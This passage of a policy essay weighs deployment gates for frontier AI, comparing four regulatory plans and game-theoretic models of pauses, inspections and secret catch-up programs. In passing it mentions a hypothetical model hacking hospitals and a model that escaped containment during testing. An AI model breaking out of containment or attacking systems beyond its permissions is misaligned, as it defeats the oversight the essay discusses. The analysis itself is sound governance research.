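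McKinnon's proposal addresses momentum more directly than the other two, but it needs a way to recognize lock-in. The feedbacks she describes suggest some signs, such as one design getting nearly all the money, or other countries speeding up their own programs in response. Somebody would have to set the measures beforehand, or supporters could always say that lock-in had not begun, and opponents that it had. McKinnon is not optimistic, because she expects governments to attach the new rules to existing institutions, hardly any of which protect future people adequately.

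### What a gate needs

Whoever makes the decision should have no stake in the result. NIH had a stake when it chose which proposals went to review, and AI companies have one when they judge their own models.

The criteria for deployment should be set before the research results are known. A body that sets them afterward may face the kind of pressure that led Anthropic to drop its promise to pause.

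Whoever makes the decision also needs the power to say no. The SPICE panel could only advise the council, but the council controlled the funding and acted on the advice.

Finally, nobody's income should depend on whether deployment is approved. American drug companies pay the regulator's application fee whether or not it approves the drug, so the regulator doesn't earn more by approving it. It is harder to arrange this independence for the people whose work is being judged, especially at a startup with only one product.

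In the invented example from earlier, a working gate could make research worth doing. When decision-makers ignored half of all warnings, the chance of deploying a harmful technology was 0.44, and with a harm of 30 the research had a value of −1.72. A gate that cuts the share of ignored warnings to a tenth lowers the chance to about 0.15 and raises the value to 0.87. Research would still be worth doing if the gate also wrongly blocked a third of the good deployments.

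Decision-makers can refuse a project more easily before most of the money is spent than near completion, when little remains to be paid, but at the earlier stage they know less about the danger. This is Collingridge's dilemma again, and it is a reason to require approval at several stages.

### Four plans for AI

Four recent plans for AI include parts of such a gate. Amodei outlined a law in November 2026, and the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation has a blueprint called *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*. The White House has agreed with six companies on deadlines for hiring outside auditors, and Illinois has made audits compulsory.

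| Plan | Who judges | What they could stop | Pressure it would reduce | Pressure it would leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's law | A government agency or testers it licenses | Training and release | Fear of domestic rivals | Foreign rivals, the need for revenue |
| ARI's blueprint | Government examiners, perhaps joined later by private ones | Development, internal use and release | Fear of domestic rivals, examiners' dependence on developers | Foreign rivals, the need for revenue |
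| White House deadlines | Auditors the companies hire | Nothing | Some of the insiders' control over information | Rivals, the need for revenue |
| Illinois audits | Independent auditors | Nothing directly | Some of the insiders' control over information | Rivals, the need for revenue |

Amodei's plan would give the government the broadest power to refuse. According to Parekh, developers would have to assess a model's risks when training or internal use begins, and the government could block a training run as well as a release. Amodei would set capability thresholds that a model could cross only with matching safety and security. He prefers this to a cap on computing power because it rewards companies for making models safer. He also wants a defined procedure to prevent arbitrary and secretive decisions. That worry is reasonable, since ARI reports that the Trump administration regularly prevents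 releases using criteria it has not specified.

The best-known part of the plan is a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a significantly more capable model to help build the next one. The wait gives evaluators time, but it ends on schedule whatever the test results, so any decision to block that use would have to be based on the thresholds.

A waiting period may not add much time. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) tested the proposal in a forecasting model built by the AI Futures Project. In the model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37. The delays are short because researchers keep working with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. The longer delay is about a third of a year, whereas Amodei had argued that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

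Anthropic has adopted the 14-day version as an experiment. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares this to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometers an hour while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. Parekh reports that safety and security teams can use the new model from the first day. This exception seems sensible but could be hard to police, because an agent that finds a fault in training software may help both kinds of research.

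Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, questions whether the industry should regulate itself, and points out that Anthropic was winning the race that Amodei wanted to slow. A public agency would answer much of this objection if the leading company didn't write the thresholds. On the same day that Amodei's essay appeared, OpenAI's leaders published one proposing capability limits that would rise only as developers proved their safeguards. It included no government role and no means of enforcement, according to Parekh, so nobody would have the authority to say no.

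ARI's blueprint has the best plan for paying examiners. It would cover developers that have used at least 10²⁶ operations to train a model and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Government examiners would do all the work at first. If private examiners joined them, developers would pay fees into a fund run by the regulator, which would then pay those examiners. The rules would also limit the share of an examiner's revenue that could come from one developer. Only the government would judge whether a developer's safety rules were good enough, and the minimum standard could rise but not fall.

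In an emergency, senior officials could immediately halt development, internal use or release. The order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it, and the court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. A model caught hacking into hospitals would meet that test. Society's growing dependence on a model probably would not, even though it is closer to the outcome predicted in the momentum argument.

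The blueprint's ordinary rules are stronger here. Developers would have to state in advance what would make them stop, and work would halt during any dispute over whether a safeguard was adequate. But the whole system would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it. By then developers might have far more to lose from a refusal and more money to spend on lobbying.

The other two plans rely more on information than on refusal. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a description of the White House agreement as "nonbinding". *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies are to hire auditors by December 31 and have set January dates for control standards and board reviews. They will choose their auditors before the standards are due. A company could ignore an auditor's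 warning, although the auditor could embarrass it for doing so.

Illinois requires audits by law, so a company can't drop them when money is short. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes the requirement as the first state law to mandate annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. Yearly audits are slow for this industry. Anthropic, for example, released a model similar to Claude Mythos Preview 15 weeks after it first used Mythos Preview. Audits could still give regulators or courts evidence they would not otherwise have.

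None of the four plans removes a company's need for revenue. Refusing deployment would do the least financial harm to a company whose older models still sold well, and the most to one that depended entirely on its next model.

### What restricting research would cost

If gates are this hard to build, a government might prefer to restrict the research itself. One drawback is that other countries may continue theirs. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leading country and a follower six months behind. If the leader halts, the follower needs 12 months to catch up, because it had been making about 81% of its progress by learning from the leader and gradually runs out of things to copy. The leader can therefore pause alone for a limited time.

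In Gan's model, a rule that slows research without stopping it can even raise the risk of catastrophe. One such rule makes the leader do its research with an older AI model, much as Amodei's waiting period would. For the leader considered alone, the chance of causing a catastrophe falls from 75% to 68%. But when the follower keeps racing, the chance of a catastrophe somewhere rises from 80% to 87%. This is because the rule slows the leader most when AI is already very capable, which gives the follower time to catch up with less safety knowledge.

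These percentages come from a deliberately grim scenario and are not estimates. They also assume that all danger ends once either country reaches the highest level of capability in the model. Under that assumption, the risk is 7% if both countries pause for 24 months and continue safety research. With the same pause, the risk is 79% if the country that is behind remains dangerous until it also reaches the highest level.

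Restricting research may also limit what researchers learn about safety. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, oppose a race but present this argument on their opponents' behalf. Researchers who study weak models often can't tell whether their findings will hold for stronger ones. Stronger models may also be able to do some of the safety research themselves.

Gan assumes that safety research stays equally productive while capability is frozen. A year of this research cuts the danger at every later capability level by about 64%. If safety researchers soon run out of things to learn from existing models, a long pause would achieve much less.

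### Computing power that builds up during a pause

Even a pause that both countries respect gets harder to maintain. In Gan's model, the countries keep installing chips, and their computing power doubles every six months. Neither country's AI improves, but the later a secret program starts, the more chips it has and the faster it catches up.

Gan assigns each country a payoff of 2.5 if both keep the agreement, 1.0 if both race, and 3.2 if it cheats and the other doesn't respond in time. If the other country detects the cheating in time, both go back to racing and the cheater gets 1.0. If the chance of timely detection is *p*, the expected payoff from cheating is 3.2 − 2.2*p*, which is less than 2.5 when *p* is above about 32%. Inspectors can therefore deter cheating without catching every case. But as the time to catch up shrinks, they have to work faster to keep the same chance of detection,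 and that costs more.

| Months into the pause | Months a secret program needs to catch up | Value of the agreement after paying for inspections |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.70 |

After 18.9 months, the agreement is worth less to each country than the 1.0 it would get from racing, and neither will pay for enough inspection. Halving the cost of inspection extends the agreement to 31.8 months, while doubling the cost prevents the agreement from starting. The countries could also promise to do equal amounts of safety research and let inspectors check, which extends the agreement to 25.5 months in Gan's example. If the follower has as much computing power as the leader, it can catch up in 4.4 months, and no agreement is possible at the original inspection cost.

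The dates depend on invented payoffs. The model also treats being overtaken during the pause as a decisive loss, although in the same scenario the leader restarts and still finishes first. The mechanism is more believable than the dates, and it suggests that an agreement would last longer if it also limited new chips, as MIRI's draft treaty and Barnett's proposal would to some extent. When Gan makes computing power double every three months instead of six, the agreement ends after 10.9 months.

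Allowing research while regulators withhold deployment has a similar problem, except that finished models build up instead of unused computing capacity. A company or government that changed its mind could start using a finished model much sooner than it could train one.

### Safety research depends on being able to stop

The argument that restrictions would mean losing safety knowledge has a strong reply. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum borrow a simple model from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. In this model, safety research raises the level of capability that a developer can handle safely, and capability research raises the level it has reached. Evaluations show when the developer's capability is about to exceed the safe level. If the developer can't stop at that point, knowing about the danger does little good.

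In the invented example, if decision-makers heed every warning, better science that raises the detection rate from 90% to 99% cuts the chance of deploying a harmful technology from 0.08 to 0.008. If they ignore every warning, the chance is 0.8 at either detection rate.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that faster development leaves researchers less time at each level. Stronger models may make safety research more productive, but if a race doubles the pace of development, researchers have half as long to work with each generation of models before the next one replaces it.

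Evaluations can be useful even without a power to stop, so the reply goes slightly too far if it implies otherwise. Anthropic also learned from its tests of Mythos Preview which requests its safeguards needed to block. A developer can use a warning to improve a model it will release regardless. The power to stop matters most when nobody knows how to fix the problem, or when fixing it takes longer than the company wants to wait.

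Safety research can depend both on access to frontier models and on someone being able to halt development. A stage gate could provide both by letting a developer build and test a model, then blocking the next step if the results are bad. The developer would still have to contain the model during the tests, which OpenAI failed to do in July 2026.
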